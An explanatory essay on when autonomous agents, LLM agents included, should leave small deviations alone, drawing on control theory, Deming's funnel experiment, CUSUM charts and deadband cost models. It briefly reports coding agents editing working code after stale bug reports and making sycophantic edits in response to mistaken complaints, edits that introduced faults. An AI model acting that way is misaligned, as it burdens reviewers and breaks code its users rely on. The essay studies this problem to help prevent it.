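# When autonomous agents should decline to act on small deviations from their goal

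## What it means for an agent to act on a deviation

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal without a person directing each step. Many such agents monitor something, such as a room's temperature, a warehouse's stock, a server or a codebase, and act when its condition differs from what their owners want. Small differences arise constantly, and an agent that corrects every one can do more harm than one that leaves some alone.

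Suppose a user tells an agent that maintains software that the program crashes when it opens an empty file. The agent has permission to edit the code and could easily write a patch, but a colleague fixed the bug last week and the report is out of date. The agent should confirm that the crash no longer happens, tell the user, and change nothing. Such cases are common. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports. In the paper's own tests, five AI models given outdated reports edited working code in 35 to 65% of cases.

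The stale bug report is an easy case because the agent checks it and finds nothing to fix. The decision is harder when the fault is real but tiny, such as a misspelled word in a log message or a page that loads a few milliseconds slower than it did last month. When should an agent that could fix such a fault leave it alone?

### The feedback loop

A thermostat is about the simplest agent that acts on deviations. The owner sets a target of 20 °C, which engineers call the setpoint. The thermometer reads 19.4 °C. The deviation is the difference between the observed state and the target, here 19.4 − 20 = −0.6 degrees. The thermostat switches the heating on, which is an intervention. The room warms, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback systems, calls the stages of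 this loop sensing, computation and actuation.

The University of Illinois lecture course *ECE 486 Control Systems* lists several things that disturb the temperature of a house: doors opening and closing, changes in the outside temperature, and changes in the number of people indoors. A thermostat handles all of them by comparing a reading with a target, and it needs no information about why the room got colder. Working without that information is also a weakness. FBSwiki notes that feedback can make a system unstable if the designer uses it badly, and that it can carry sensor noise into the system. A thermostat that responded to every tiny fluctuation in its thermometer's reading would keep switching the boiler on and off.

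Much of the world's software runs on the same loop. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters of computers, relies on many small controllers, each of which compares a desired state with the current one and makes or requests changes to bring them closer. If a job needs five copies of a program and only four are running, a controller requests a fifth. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* says that a cluster may never reach a stable state, and that this doesn't matter as long as the controllers can keep making useful changes. That is reasonable when a correction means starting one more copy of a program, but much less reasonable when each correction is an edit to source code that a person has to review.

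### What a language model adds

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or an email account, over many steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. It describes a loop, familiar to control engineers, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats.

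The thermostat has only one switch, but an LLM agent instructed to keep a service healthy can restart it, rewrite its configuration, delete old files or message the engineer on duty, without anyone listing these options beforehand. The agent often has to work out the target too. "Keep the tests passing" is fairly exact, but "keep the codebase in good shape" leaves unclear whether a clumsy function that works counts as a deviation, and an agent with a target that vague can find deviations wherever it looks.

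LLM agents also increasingly run over and over without anyone asking. OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes for a "heartbeat" check. At that pace, an agent that intervenes needlessly in one check out of fifty does so nearly once a day. People leave this kind of work largely to the machine: in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, routine monitoring of system health during heartbeat checks scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk. (Claude itself assigned the scores, so they are rough.)

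Agents' instructions differ in how they treat inaction. OpenClaw's default prompt tells the agent to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention, and the software normally hides that code word from the user. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for programmers, gives a sample prompt for an agent that checks a feedback channel every hour, telling it not to stop until every bug report is "triaged, actioned, and responded to". This wording leans towards action, although closing a stale report would reasonably count as dealing with it.

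Unlike a thermostat, an LLM agent can also investigate or ask before it acts. It can read the logs, rerun a failing test, or put a question to its owner. In Anthropic's usage data, when the coding agent Claude Code stopped on its own, 21% of the stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 11% were to get approval before acting. But Anthropic points out that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Checking without asking anyone still uses tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. OpenClaw's documentation estimates that a heartbeat check consumes about 100,000 tokens if it sends the whole conversation history, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session.

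### Noise, drift and the cost of acting

Noise is random variation that no single correction can remove. The temperature in a well-heated room may vary between 19.8 and 20.2 °C all afternoon, however the thermostat responds to any one reading. In programming, flaky tests are a form of noise because they pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Drift is a lasting change in the underlying state that accumulates if nobody corrects it. For example, a house loses a little more heat each week as autumn goes on, and a codebase's libraries become more outdated with every new release. A single reading of 19.8 °C isn't enough to distinguish noise from the start of a drift.

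An intervention is an action that changes the state of the system, as opposed to looking, asking or waiting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for whether agents hold back when they should, divides its tools into lookup tools, which only read; verify tools, which check a condition; and commit tools, which change something. Of the 541 tools in its simulated environments, 176 are commit tools, and the other 365 leave the state unchanged. The distinction is not always clear. Gloaguen and colleagues let their agents add tests and comments freely and count only changes to executable code as interventions, though a maintainer who has to read unnecessary tests might count those too.

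Action cost is the work, wear and risk an intervention creates, apart from its effect on the deviation. For the thermostat, this is mostly wear on the boiler each time it starts. A one-line patch takes almost no effort to write, but someone has to review it, it can conflict with colleagues' unfinished work, and it may introduce a new fault. Hardly any of this burden falls on the agent, so it is easy to leave out of the agent's instructions. Catastrophe is rarely the largest part of action cost. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents are irreversible. Gloaguen and colleagues worry more that agents processing thousands of changes a week could steadily fill a codebase with unnecessary edits.

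The last term is the no-action baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) represents doing nothing as a special action, the noop, which is assumed to have the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. Because the world keeps changing without the agent, the baseline can differ from the present state. The room may go on cooling, the sun may come out, or another engineer may already be working on the bug. Judging an intervention therefore means comparing the future with it to the future without it, and the agent observes only one of the two.

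An agent can go wrong in two ways. Over-intervention is intervening when the no-action baseline would have been as good or better, and over-abstention is holding back when an intervention was needed. Restraint means intervening when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and only then, so an agent that never intervenes avoids over-intervention but does not show restraint.

### How restraint differs from refusal

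Restraint is hard to recognise from the outside, because an agent can leave a codebase untouched for quite different reasons.

An agent that declines to act may be refusing, as when someone asks it for malicious code and it declines because of the harm the code would do. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call this safety refusal and note that it can occur even when the model is capable of complying. They separate it from epistemic abstention, where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for instance because the question rests on a false premise. The stale bug report comes close to epistemic abstention, because its premise that there is a bug is false. The misspelled log message fits neither category. A request to correct it is harmless, and the agent can see what is wrong and how to fix it, so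 its only reason to hold back is that the correction isn't worth making.

Research on abstention in language models offers little guidance for that situation, much less than control engineering does. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, proposes that a model should withhold an answer if the query is unanswerable, if the model's confidence is too low, or if the query or the answer conflicts with human values. None of these conditions depends on whether the problem is large enough to justify acting. That is understandable, because much of this research concerns question answering, where, as Liu and colleagues observe, the decision can't alter the environment and the worst outcome is a wrong answer. They extend abstention to agents with tools in their own definition, which says the agent should withhold an action when the result would be "incorrect, harmful, or epistemically unjustified".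 That definition would still allow an edit that is correct, harmless and well-founded but not worth a reviewer's time.

An agent may also fail to act because it didn't notice the problem. A thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 20 °C will leave the heating off all winter, but that isn't restraint. *SWE-sweep* (2026) measures the ability to notice problems separately from the ability to respond to a complaint. Its agents receive a codebase with no bug report and have to find and repair the faults, and they are graded on whether tests that used to fail now pass. An agent could do badly at this without ever changing correct code. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) distinguishes sensitivity, which is whether the agent fixes a bug that exists, from specificity, which is whether it notices and stops when there is nothing to fix. The broken thermostat has perfect specificity because it never heats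 a room that is already warm.

The agent may also see a deviation that merits correction but lack the permission or the right tool to correct it. AgentAbstain has separate categories for missing tools and for tools that fail partway through a task. Somebody else still has to act, so the agent needs to report the problem. Liu and colleagues accordingly give no credit to an agent that halts without explanation. An agent that has rightly left a trivial deviation alone has no problem to hand over, and its silence may be welcome in a loop that runs every half hour.

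### Four reasons to leave a small deviation alone

A little notation makes the reasons easier to tell apart. Let D₀ be the expected harm from the deviation under the no-action baseline, D₁ the expected harm from whatever deviation remains after the intervention, and C the action cost. Intervening is worthwhile when

D₀ − D₁ > C.

A small deviation can fall short of this in four ways.

1. **It may be noise.** Correcting it then removes nothing lasting, and D₀ − D₁ is close to zero or even negative. Oregon State University, in a guide to control charts (graphs that help manufacturers tell ordinary variation from a real change), warns that while a process stays within its expected range, even searching for a problem is probably a waste of time.
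2. **The action may cost more than the deviation.** The deviation is real and would last, but C is larger than anything the correction could gain. Engineers often handle this with a deadband, a range of deviations around the target within which the agent does nothing.
3. **The action may itself go wrong.** The heating overshoots and the room ends up too hot, which raises D₁, or a patch breaks some other part of the program, which raises C. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard coding agents responded to between 56 and 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model, with an unnecessary edit, and such edits introduced faults into code that had been working.
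4. **It may correct itself.** Someone has opened the front door and will close it again in a minute. D₀ was small from the start, however low the thermometer dipped.

More than one of these reasons can apply at once, but they call for different information. Further readings help an agent recognise noise and passing disturbances, because both become apparent over time, but they don't help it judge whether a correction is worth making. Even if a thermostat measures to a hundredth of a degree and confirms that the room is 0.1 degrees too cold, starting the boiler may still not be worthwhile.

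## Why correcting random variation makes results worse

A correction that responds to noise can do harm even if making it uses no resources. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, demonstrated this with a funnel, a marble and a sheet of paper. The funnel hangs from a stand above a target on the paper. The operator drops the marble through the funnel, marks where it stops, and repeats. The marble rattles in the funnel and rolls after it lands, so it rarely stops in the same place twice. Between drops, the operator may move the funnel to try to get the next drop closer to the target.

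### Four rules for moving the funnel

Deming compared four rules and credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson of the Nashua Corporation, as Georgantzas and Orsini note in *Tampering Dynamics*. In *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, Reshef works through 15 drops along a single line, using the same random displacements of the marble under every rule. The table gives the largest miss in those 15 drops. It also gives the long-run variance (the average squared distance from the target) from Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment*, where σ² is the variance when the funnel is left alone.

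| Rule | What the operator does after each drop | Variance | Largest miss in 15 drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Leaves the funnel over the target | σ² | 5 |
| 2 | Moves the funnel from its present position, by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction | 2σ² | 10 |
| 3 | Does the same, but measures the move from the target | grows without limit | 16 |
| 4 | Moves the funnel over the spot where the marble last stopped | grows without limit | 7 |

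Rule 2 sounds the most sensible because many people would do the same after missing with their first rifle shot. In Reshef's example, the funnel is at −2 for the fifth drop, and chance pushes the marble 5 units right, to 3. The operator therefore moves the funnel 3 units left, to −5. On the next drop, chance pushes the marble 5 units left, to −10. If the funnel had been over the target, the marble would have stopped at −5.

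Rule 3 makes the marble swing from side to side, further each time. Georgantzas and Orsini compare this to a price war, in which each shop responds only to the other's last move. Their example of Rule 4 is a firm that draws each new set of blueprints from the previous set instead of from the building, so that small mistakes accumulate. An LLM agent runs the same risk if it keeps rewriting its notes from the previous version without going back to the source.

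Deming called such adjustments "tampering". In *Lec 20*, a lecture from an MIT course on manufacturing, Hardt (2008) describes a mineral-processing plant where operators constantly changed the settings. With the management's agreement, a researcher secretly disconnected their controls, and the plant's output became less variable. The anecdote is second-hand and told from memory, but the mathematics shows why it could happen.

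### Why full correction doubles the variance

Put the target at zero. Let uₜ be the position of the funnel at drop t, and eₜ the random distance that the marble then travels, which has variance σ² and doesn't depend on earlier drops. The marble stops at

yₜ = uₜ + eₜ.

Under Rule 2 the operator subtracts the whole miss from the funnel's position, so the next position is uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − yₜ = −eₜ. The next drop therefore stops at

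yₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ.

Each drop's deviation from the target is its own random roll minus the previous one. The two rolls are independent, so their variances add, giving σ² + σ² = 2σ². Without the operator's adjustment, the previous roll would have had no effect on the next drop.

A more cautious operator might correct only a fraction g of each miss. The funnel's next position is then uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − g·yₜ = (1 − g)uₜ − g·eₜ. After many drops the variance of that position settles at some value V, which has to satisfy V = (1 − g)²V + g²σ². Solving this gives V = gσ²/(2 − g), and adding the next roll's own σ² gives the variance of the marble's resting place:

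2σ²/(2 − g).

Correcting half of each miss raises the variance by a third, and correcting a tenth raises it by about 5%. The variance is lowest when g, the fraction of each miss that is corrected, is zero. It climbs quickly above g = 1 and grows without limit at g = 2. Hardt and Siu give the same formula in *Cycle to Cycle Manufacturing Process Control* for a machine that an operator adjusts after each part, and their experiments on a metal-bending process closely followed the predictions.

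### Processes that drift

All of this assumes that the process varies around a fixed level. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, replied that adjustment does increase the variance in some situations, but that these are uncommon in continuous-process industries such as chemicals, where active control had worked very well for decades. If the funnel's stand slips a little between drops, an operator who follows Rule 1 and never moves the funnel will end up dropping marbles far from the target.

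A worked example shows how much correction is best when noise and drift occur together. Let the noise have variance 1, and let the underlying level also take a small random step before each reading, with variance 0.01. A typical step is then a tenth of the size of the noise, too small to see in any one reading. The equation for V gains an extra 0.01, and the total variance under a constant fraction g becomes

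1 + (g² + 0.01)/(g(2 − g)).

- Full correction (g = 1) gives 2.01, almost the same as without drift.
- The best constant fraction is about 0.095, which gives 1.105.
- With no correction, the variance is 1 + 0.01t after t steps if the process starts on target. It reaches 2 after 100 steps and 3 after 200, and keeps growing.

For the first hundred steps, doing nothing works better than correcting each miss in full, but by the tenth step it is already worse than correcting a small fraction of each miss. The small correction also does little harm if there is no drift. In that case, correcting 9.5% of each miss raises the variance only from 1 to 1.05.

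The small fraction works because it makes the funnel's position depend on a weighted average of many past readings. The latest counts for 9.5%, the one before for 8.6%, and earlier readings for progressively less. Random errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in that average, while a lasting change in the level remains.

The best fraction depends on how strong the drift is relative to the noise. If the drift had a variance of 1 per step, as large as the noise, the best fraction would be about 0.62. Faced with a deviation of 1.5, the operator should move the funnel by 0.14 in the weakly drifting process and by 0.93 in the strongly drifting one. Since the deviation is the same size in both, size alone can't determine the right response. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, likewise conclude that the best control scheme depends on the kind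 of disturbance, on how the process responds, and on the costs. (The example treats adjustments as free; if each carries a fixed cost, many tiny corrections are a poor idea even when the process drifts.)

Operators at a General Electric polymer plant aimed for a viscosity of 100 units by adjusting the amount of catalyst they added to each batch. The reactors never emptied completely and the plant reused its solvents, so one thick batch tended to follow another. In *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992) calculated from 106 batches made in 1988 that the typical miss would have been 6.00 units with a constant dose of catalyst. The operators, adjusting by judgment, had kept it to 4.15, so their adjustments helped, unlike those in Hardt's story. A formula that cancelled about 60% of the last miss and let earlier adjustments gradually fade would have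 reduced it to an estimated 2.96. After the plant adopted the formula, the typical miss in 213 batches was 3.48, compared with an estimated 8.62 without any adjustment.

An operator at the plant could also overcorrect without meaning to. The rule of thumb there was that an extra gallon of catalyst raised the viscosity by 0.75 units, half the 1.5 that Vander Wiel and colleagues settled on. Anyone who trusted the rule and tried to cancel each miss exactly would have made each correction twice as large as needed. This corresponds to g = 2, the point at which the funnel's variance has no limit. An agent that underestimates the effect of its actions can make the same mistake.

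### Telling noise from change

An agent seldom knows in advance whether the process it monitors is stable or drifting. It can use a control chart to find out. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the chart in a May 1924 memorandum, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST. The user collects readings from a period when the process was behaving normally, calculates their average and standard deviation, and usually sets limits three standard deviations above and below the average. The user then treats readings within the limits as noise and looks for a cause when one falls outside them.

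Suppose an agent checks a web page every half hour, and the page normally takes 200 milliseconds to load, with a standard deviation of 10. Limits at three standard deviations are then 170 and 230 milliseconds. If the readings follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, 0.27% of them will fall outside these limits by chance, which is one false alarm in about 370 readings, or roughly one every eight days. With limits at two standard deviations, the agent would have about two false alarms a day.

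Wide limits make the chart slow to detect small changes. If a new release permanently slows the page by 10 milliseconds (one standard deviation), the chart will take 44 readings on average to signal the change, which is most of a day. A lasting shift of 5 milliseconds takes about 155 readings, or more than three days.

These figures depend on assumptions that real data often violate. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023) warn in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that standard charts can give many misleading signals when successive readings are similar. Page-load times probably are, because a busy half hour tends to follow another busy one. Zwetsloot and colleagues also advise users to set the false-alarm rate by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missing a real change, although most researchers assume an average of 200 or 370 readings between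 false alarms.

The limits are calculated from the past behaviour of the process, not from what the owner wants. Suppose the owner wants the page to load within 215 milliseconds. About one reading in fifteen will exceed that target even if nothing has changed, and an agent that retunes the server after each one is following Rule 2. The owner may still have good reason to be dissatisfied. NIST points out that "in control" only means predictable, and that a process can be predictable and still perform badly. The remedy is to change the process itself, for example with a faster database. Similarly, editing a program after each random failure of a flaky test achieves nothing, but someone can repair the test.

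### Adding up small deviations

The control chart is slow with small shifts because it judges each reading on its own. A run of ten readings, all slightly high, never crosses a limit, although such a run would be very unlikely if the process were stable. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total instead. For upward changes, the total after reading i is

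Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − target − k),

where xᵢ is the reading and k is a small allowance that the chart subtracts each time. A second total does the same for downward changes. When either total exceeds a threshold h, the chart signals a change. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up, and the zero stops a long quiet period from hiding a later rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k at half the shift that the user wants to detect. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, in units of the standard deviation.

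The next table shows those settings applied to two invented series of ten readings, measured in standard deviations from the target. The deviations are the same sizes in both series, but in the first they are all above the target, while in the second they fall on both sides.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided series | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
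| Larger of its two totals | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 | **5.8** |
| Two-sided series | 0.9 | −1.4 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| Larger of its two totals | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

No reading in either series comes near three standard deviations, so an ordinary control chart would never signal a change. The CUSUM signals a change at the tenth reading of the one-sided series and never comes close to signaling one in the other. Many small deviations in the same direction are evidence of drift, even if each alone would be unremarkable.

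JMP, a maker of statistics software, publishes the average number of readings that each chart needs before it signals, with the settings used above:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Control chart | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the ordinary chart, with fewer false alarms. It would detect the slow web page in about five hours instead of 22. The ordinary chart is better at catching large, sudden changes, and Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run both.

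Small deviations in a stable process don't add up, because each reading varies around the same level whether or not anyone responded to the last one. If deviations do add up, they must lean in one direction, and the running total will show it. An agent can therefore leave each small deviation alone as long as it keeps a record, which takes only two totals for each quantity it monitors. An agent that starts a fresh session for every check to save tokens will lose these totals unless it writes them to a file.

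A signal from the chart shows that something has changed, and the best response may be to find out what. At the polymer plant, Vander Wiel and colleagues ran a CUSUM chart alongside the automatic adjustments. It led staff to a faulty valve that had been leaving catalyst in a pipe, and to problems with reactor cooling. Without the chart, the adjustments would have kept partly compensating for both faults. MacGregor had earlier written that such control strategies "might be thought of as bandaids". With both the adjustments and the chart in place, the standard deviation of the viscosity fell by 35%.

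A CUSUM can only add up what someone measures. Load times and failing tests are easy to count, but a codebase can also deteriorate through hundreds of slightly clumsy functions in different files, each with a different kind of flaw. A CUSUM can't detect that drift until someone chooses a way to measure it. Even then, a change the chart detects may be too small to matter. Zwetsloot and colleagues criticise the common assumption in research that a chart should catch every shift, however small, as fast as possible.

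## Deadbands: how large a deviation must be to justify the cost of acting

A deadband gives an exact rule for when a deviation is large enough to justify the cost of correcting it. Let x be the deviation and d a threshold the designer chooses. The agent does nothing while x is between −d and d, and acts when x reaches either edge. A complete rule also specifies how far the action moves the state, which may be all the way to the target or only back inside the band.

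Washington State's administrative code (*WAC 51-11C-40341, Section C403.4.1*) requires a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling to have a deadband of at least 5°F (2.8°C), a temperature range in which it shuts both off or cuts them to a minimum. Without this gap, the heating and air conditioning could repeatedly counteract each other. The code exempts uses that need precise temperatures, where even small deviations matter.

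### A fixed price for each adjustment

The classic argument for a deadband comes from factories. In 1963 the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins contrasted a chemical process, where being off target is usually the main expense, with a machine tool, where even a small adjustment is expensive. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) describes their result for the machine tool. The result assumes that every adjustment costs the same, that the harm from a deviation rises with its square, and that the process is noisy and drifts if nobody adjusts it.

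Under these assumptions, the cheapest policy in the long run is a deadband. At each step the operator forecasts the next deviation and leaves the machine alone if the forecast lies between two limits, equally far above and below the target. Once the forecast crosses a limit, the operator makes a single adjustment that cancels the entire forecast deviation.

The forecast is a weighted average of past readings, like the one that worked best for the drifting funnel. Suppose the costs in that example justify a band of ±0.77. Noise alone, with a variance of 1, would put more than two in five readings outside the band, so an operator who applied it to raw readings would be tampering. A single reading of 3 moves the forecast by only 0.29, which is well within the band.

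Del Castillo and Göb compare the policy to a Shewhart control chart for forecasts, except that the limits come from balancing two costs. They report that Crowder (1992) found the best limits "funnel out" towards the end of a production run. The limits widen because a late correction has little time to recoup its cost. By the same logic, an agent maintaining a program that its owner will retire next month should tolerate some faults that it would otherwise repair.

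### Acting at a threshold or on a schedule

An agent could also limit its interventions by acting at fixed times, such as once a day. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) calculated how much better it does if it instead acts only when the deviation reaches a threshold.

In the simplest case, a quantity starts at its target of zero and drifts at random. Its change over each hour has variance 1 and doesn't depend on earlier changes. The agent watches continuously and resets the quantity to zero as soon as it reaches d or −d.

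The mean time between actions is **d²** hours. The variances of independent changes add up, so the expected value of x² after t hours is t. Likewise, the expected value of x² when x first reaches an edge equals the mean time it takes to get there, and x² at an edge is exactly d².

For the variance, one needs to know how much time the quantity spends at each distance from the target. Åström and Bernhardsson show that the long-run probability density is a triangle, highest at the target and zero at the edges:

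f(x) = (d − |x|)/d².

Averaging x² over this density gives (2/d²)(d⁴/3 − d⁴/4) = **d²/6**.

If the agent instead acts every h = d² hours, whatever the deviation, it acts equally often on average. If it can also reset the quantity instantly, the variance climbs from 0 to h between resets and averages h/2, three times as much as with the threshold. A conventional periodic controller, which applies a steady push throughout each interval instead of an instant reset, has 4.7 times the variance of the threshold policy. Most of the threshold's advantage over the conventional controller therefore comes from the timing of the actions. On a fixed schedule, the agent sometimes acts when the deviation is close to zero, and leaves large deviations uncorrected until the next scheduled action.

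*Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions* (Nishida and Okano, 2026) extends the comparison to systems with several variables and noisy sensors, and adds a fixed penalty for every action. The controller compares the possible patterns of acting and waiting over the next few steps, assuming that it will then return to a fixed schedule, and picks the pattern with the lowest total penalty. Nishida and Okano proved that this never does worse than the schedule and, under further conditions that a designer can check in advance, does strictly better. The guarantee is relative to the schedule the designer chose, which may not be the best one.

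Acting only when a deviation crosses a threshold is not always better than acting on a fixed schedule. *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ₂ gain of h∞ optimal periodic control* (2023) considers the worst possible disturbances instead of random ones. It shows that, under mild technical assumptions, no threshold strategy can offer a better guarantee than the best periodic controller without communicating more often. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (2023) studies agents that try to agree on a common value, and proves that in its setting a schedule outperforms thresholds beyond a certain number of agents. A rule that suits a single agent may therefore be a poor choice for a large team.

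### The best width

A wide band saves on actions but allows larger deviations. To find the best compromise, let the drift have variance s² per hour, so that the mean time between actions becomes d²/s². Let each action cost c, and let a deviation of x cost q·x² per hour. The total cost per hour is then

c·s²/d² + q·d²/6.

The first term falls as the band widens and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to d² to zero gives c·s²/d⁴ = q/6, or

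**d⁴ = 6c·s²/q.**

With s² = q = 1 and c = 6, the best half-width is 2.45. The agent acts every 6 hours on average, the typical deviation is 1, and the total cost is 2 per hour, half of it from actions and half from deviations. Resetting the quantity at every half-hourly check would reduce the typical deviation to 0.5 but raise the total cost to about 12 per hour.

If c rises to 96, the half-width doubles to 4.90 and the agent acts every 24 hours. The cost of acting has to increase sixteenfold to double the band because the width is proportional to the fourth root of the cost.

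Faster drift also widens the best band. With c = 6, quadrupling the drift variance raises the best half-width from 2.45 to 3.46. The agent still acts more often, every 3 hours instead of every 6, because the quantity reaches the wider limits sooner. If the agent kept its old band, it would act every hour and a half.

All this assumes that the agent notices at once when the quantity reaches an edge. Åström and Bernhardsson found that periodic checks work almost as well as continuous watching if the gap between them is much shorter than the average time between actions.

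### How the shape of the action cost changes the rule

Investors face the same problem as the machine operator. Suppose someone wants to keep 52% of their wealth in shares. The proportion drifts as prices move, and correcting it means paying to trade. Altarovici, Muhle-Karbe and Soner (2013), in *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs*, work out the best policy for a fixed fee of $1 per trade. An investor with $5,000 should wait until the proportion reaches 45% or 59%, and one with $100,000 until it reaches 49% or 55%. Either should then trade all the way back to 52%, because the fee doesn't depend on the size of the trade. The formula for this band has the same fourth-root form as the one above.

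A broker who charges a percentage of each trade creates a different incentive. Moving the last dollar back to the target then costs as much as moving the first, but brings almost no benefit. According to Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, the investor should make only the smallest trades that keep the portfolio inside the band. In the notation used here, with a price of k per unit of correction, the quantity is equally likely to be anywhere in the band, so its variance is d²/3. The agent has to push it back by s²/(2d) units per hour. Minimising k·s²/(2d) + q·d²/3 gives

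d³ = 3k·s²/(4q),

which matches the cube-root rule that Muhle-Karbe and colleagues give for small costs.

If the cost rises with the square of the correction, the band disappears. A very small trade costs almost nothing, so no deviation is too small to correct. A large trade is prohibitively expensive, so the investor always trades towards the target at a limited speed.

Acting often carries more than one kind of cost. *Rebalancing with Linear and Quadratic Costs* (2014) finds that adding a quadratic cost to a proportional one leaves a band but narrows it, because the investor can no longer correct quickly and has to start earlier. For a fixed fee plus a proportional cost, *Stochastic Cash Management with Fixed and Proportional Transaction Costs* uses an outer pair of limits that trigger a correction and an inner pair where the correction stops.

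| Cost of a correction | When the agent acts | How far it corrects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | At the edge of a band | To the target |
| Proportional to its size | At the edge of a band | Only to the edge |
| Fixed plus proportional | At the outer limits | To the inner limits |
| Quadratic | All the time | A little at a time |
| Proportional plus quadratic | Outside a narrower band | Gradually, towards the band |

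Shops usually correct their stock in one direction only, since they can order more goods but can't easily send them back. Herbert Scarf proved that if an order costs a fixed fee plus a price per item, the best policy is to wait until stock falls to a lower level, then order enough to bring it up to a higher one. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* extends this to a shop that stays open indefinitely. *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory* requires only that the expected cost of having too much or too little stock be convex, which roughly means that each further unit of surplus or shortage adds at least as much cost as the one before.

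Much of the time spent on a software patch doesn't depend on its size, because a reviewer has to open it, recall how the code works and wait for the tests to run. An agent can therefore save a lot of time by collecting trivial faults and fixing them together. Suppose that a codebase's log messages gain three misspellings a week, that each wastes half a minute of readers' time a week until someone corrects it, and that a patch takes 20 minutes however many it corrects. If the agent sends a patch every T weeks, the average time lost is 20/T + 0.75T minutes a week. This is lowest, at just under 8 minutes, when T is about five weeks and about 15 misspellings have accumulated. A separate patch for each misspelling would take an hour a week. Batching is less useful for patches that are hard to review, because if review effort grows faster than the length of the patch, smaller and earlier patches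 are better.

When one action corrects several deviations, the agent should judge them together. Del Castillo and Göb give an example from chipmaking, where operators polishing silicon wafers care about both the polishing speed and the evenness of the result. Each adjustment changes two settings at once, and the rule is to adjust when the sizes of the two deviations add up to more than 2.78 in standardised units. Two deviations of 1.5 are therefore enough to justify an adjustment, but a deviation of 2.5 is not if the other measurement is on target.

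### Adjustments that miss

A deadband can be worthwhile even if adjustments have no fixed cost. Del Castillo and Göb report that Jensen and Vardeman (1993) found a form of deadband to be the best policy in that case, assuming that the operator can't set the machine exactly.

Suppose a page loads 30 milliseconds too slowly, and the agent's attempts to retune the server typically leave an error of 40 milliseconds in either direction. After one step, the squared deviation is 900 if the agent does nothing and 1,600 on average if it acts. The agent should expect to make the deviation worse by acting whenever it is smaller than 40 milliseconds.

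According to *Optimization of checking interval and adjustment limit for random-walking process* (2013), limits should be wider and checks more frequent when the result of an adjustment is more uncertain. Limits should be narrower when the delay is longer, because the process keeps drifting in the meantime. An LLM agent can have reason to wait for a larger deviation because its patches sometimes introduce new faults, but also reason to start sooner because those patches may spend days in a queue for review.

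### Growing deviations, hard limits and one-sided harm

In the basic model, a deviation is as likely to shrink as to grow. A backlog of failed jobs that keep retrying, however, grows faster the longer it gets. Åström and Bernhardsson also analyse such processes. Suppose that, besides drifting randomly, a deviation grows at a rate that would by itself multiply it by 2.7 every hour. Widening the band from 1 to 2 then lengthens the mean time between actions from 0.74 to 1.59 hours, compared with an increase from 1 to 4 hours under random drift alone.

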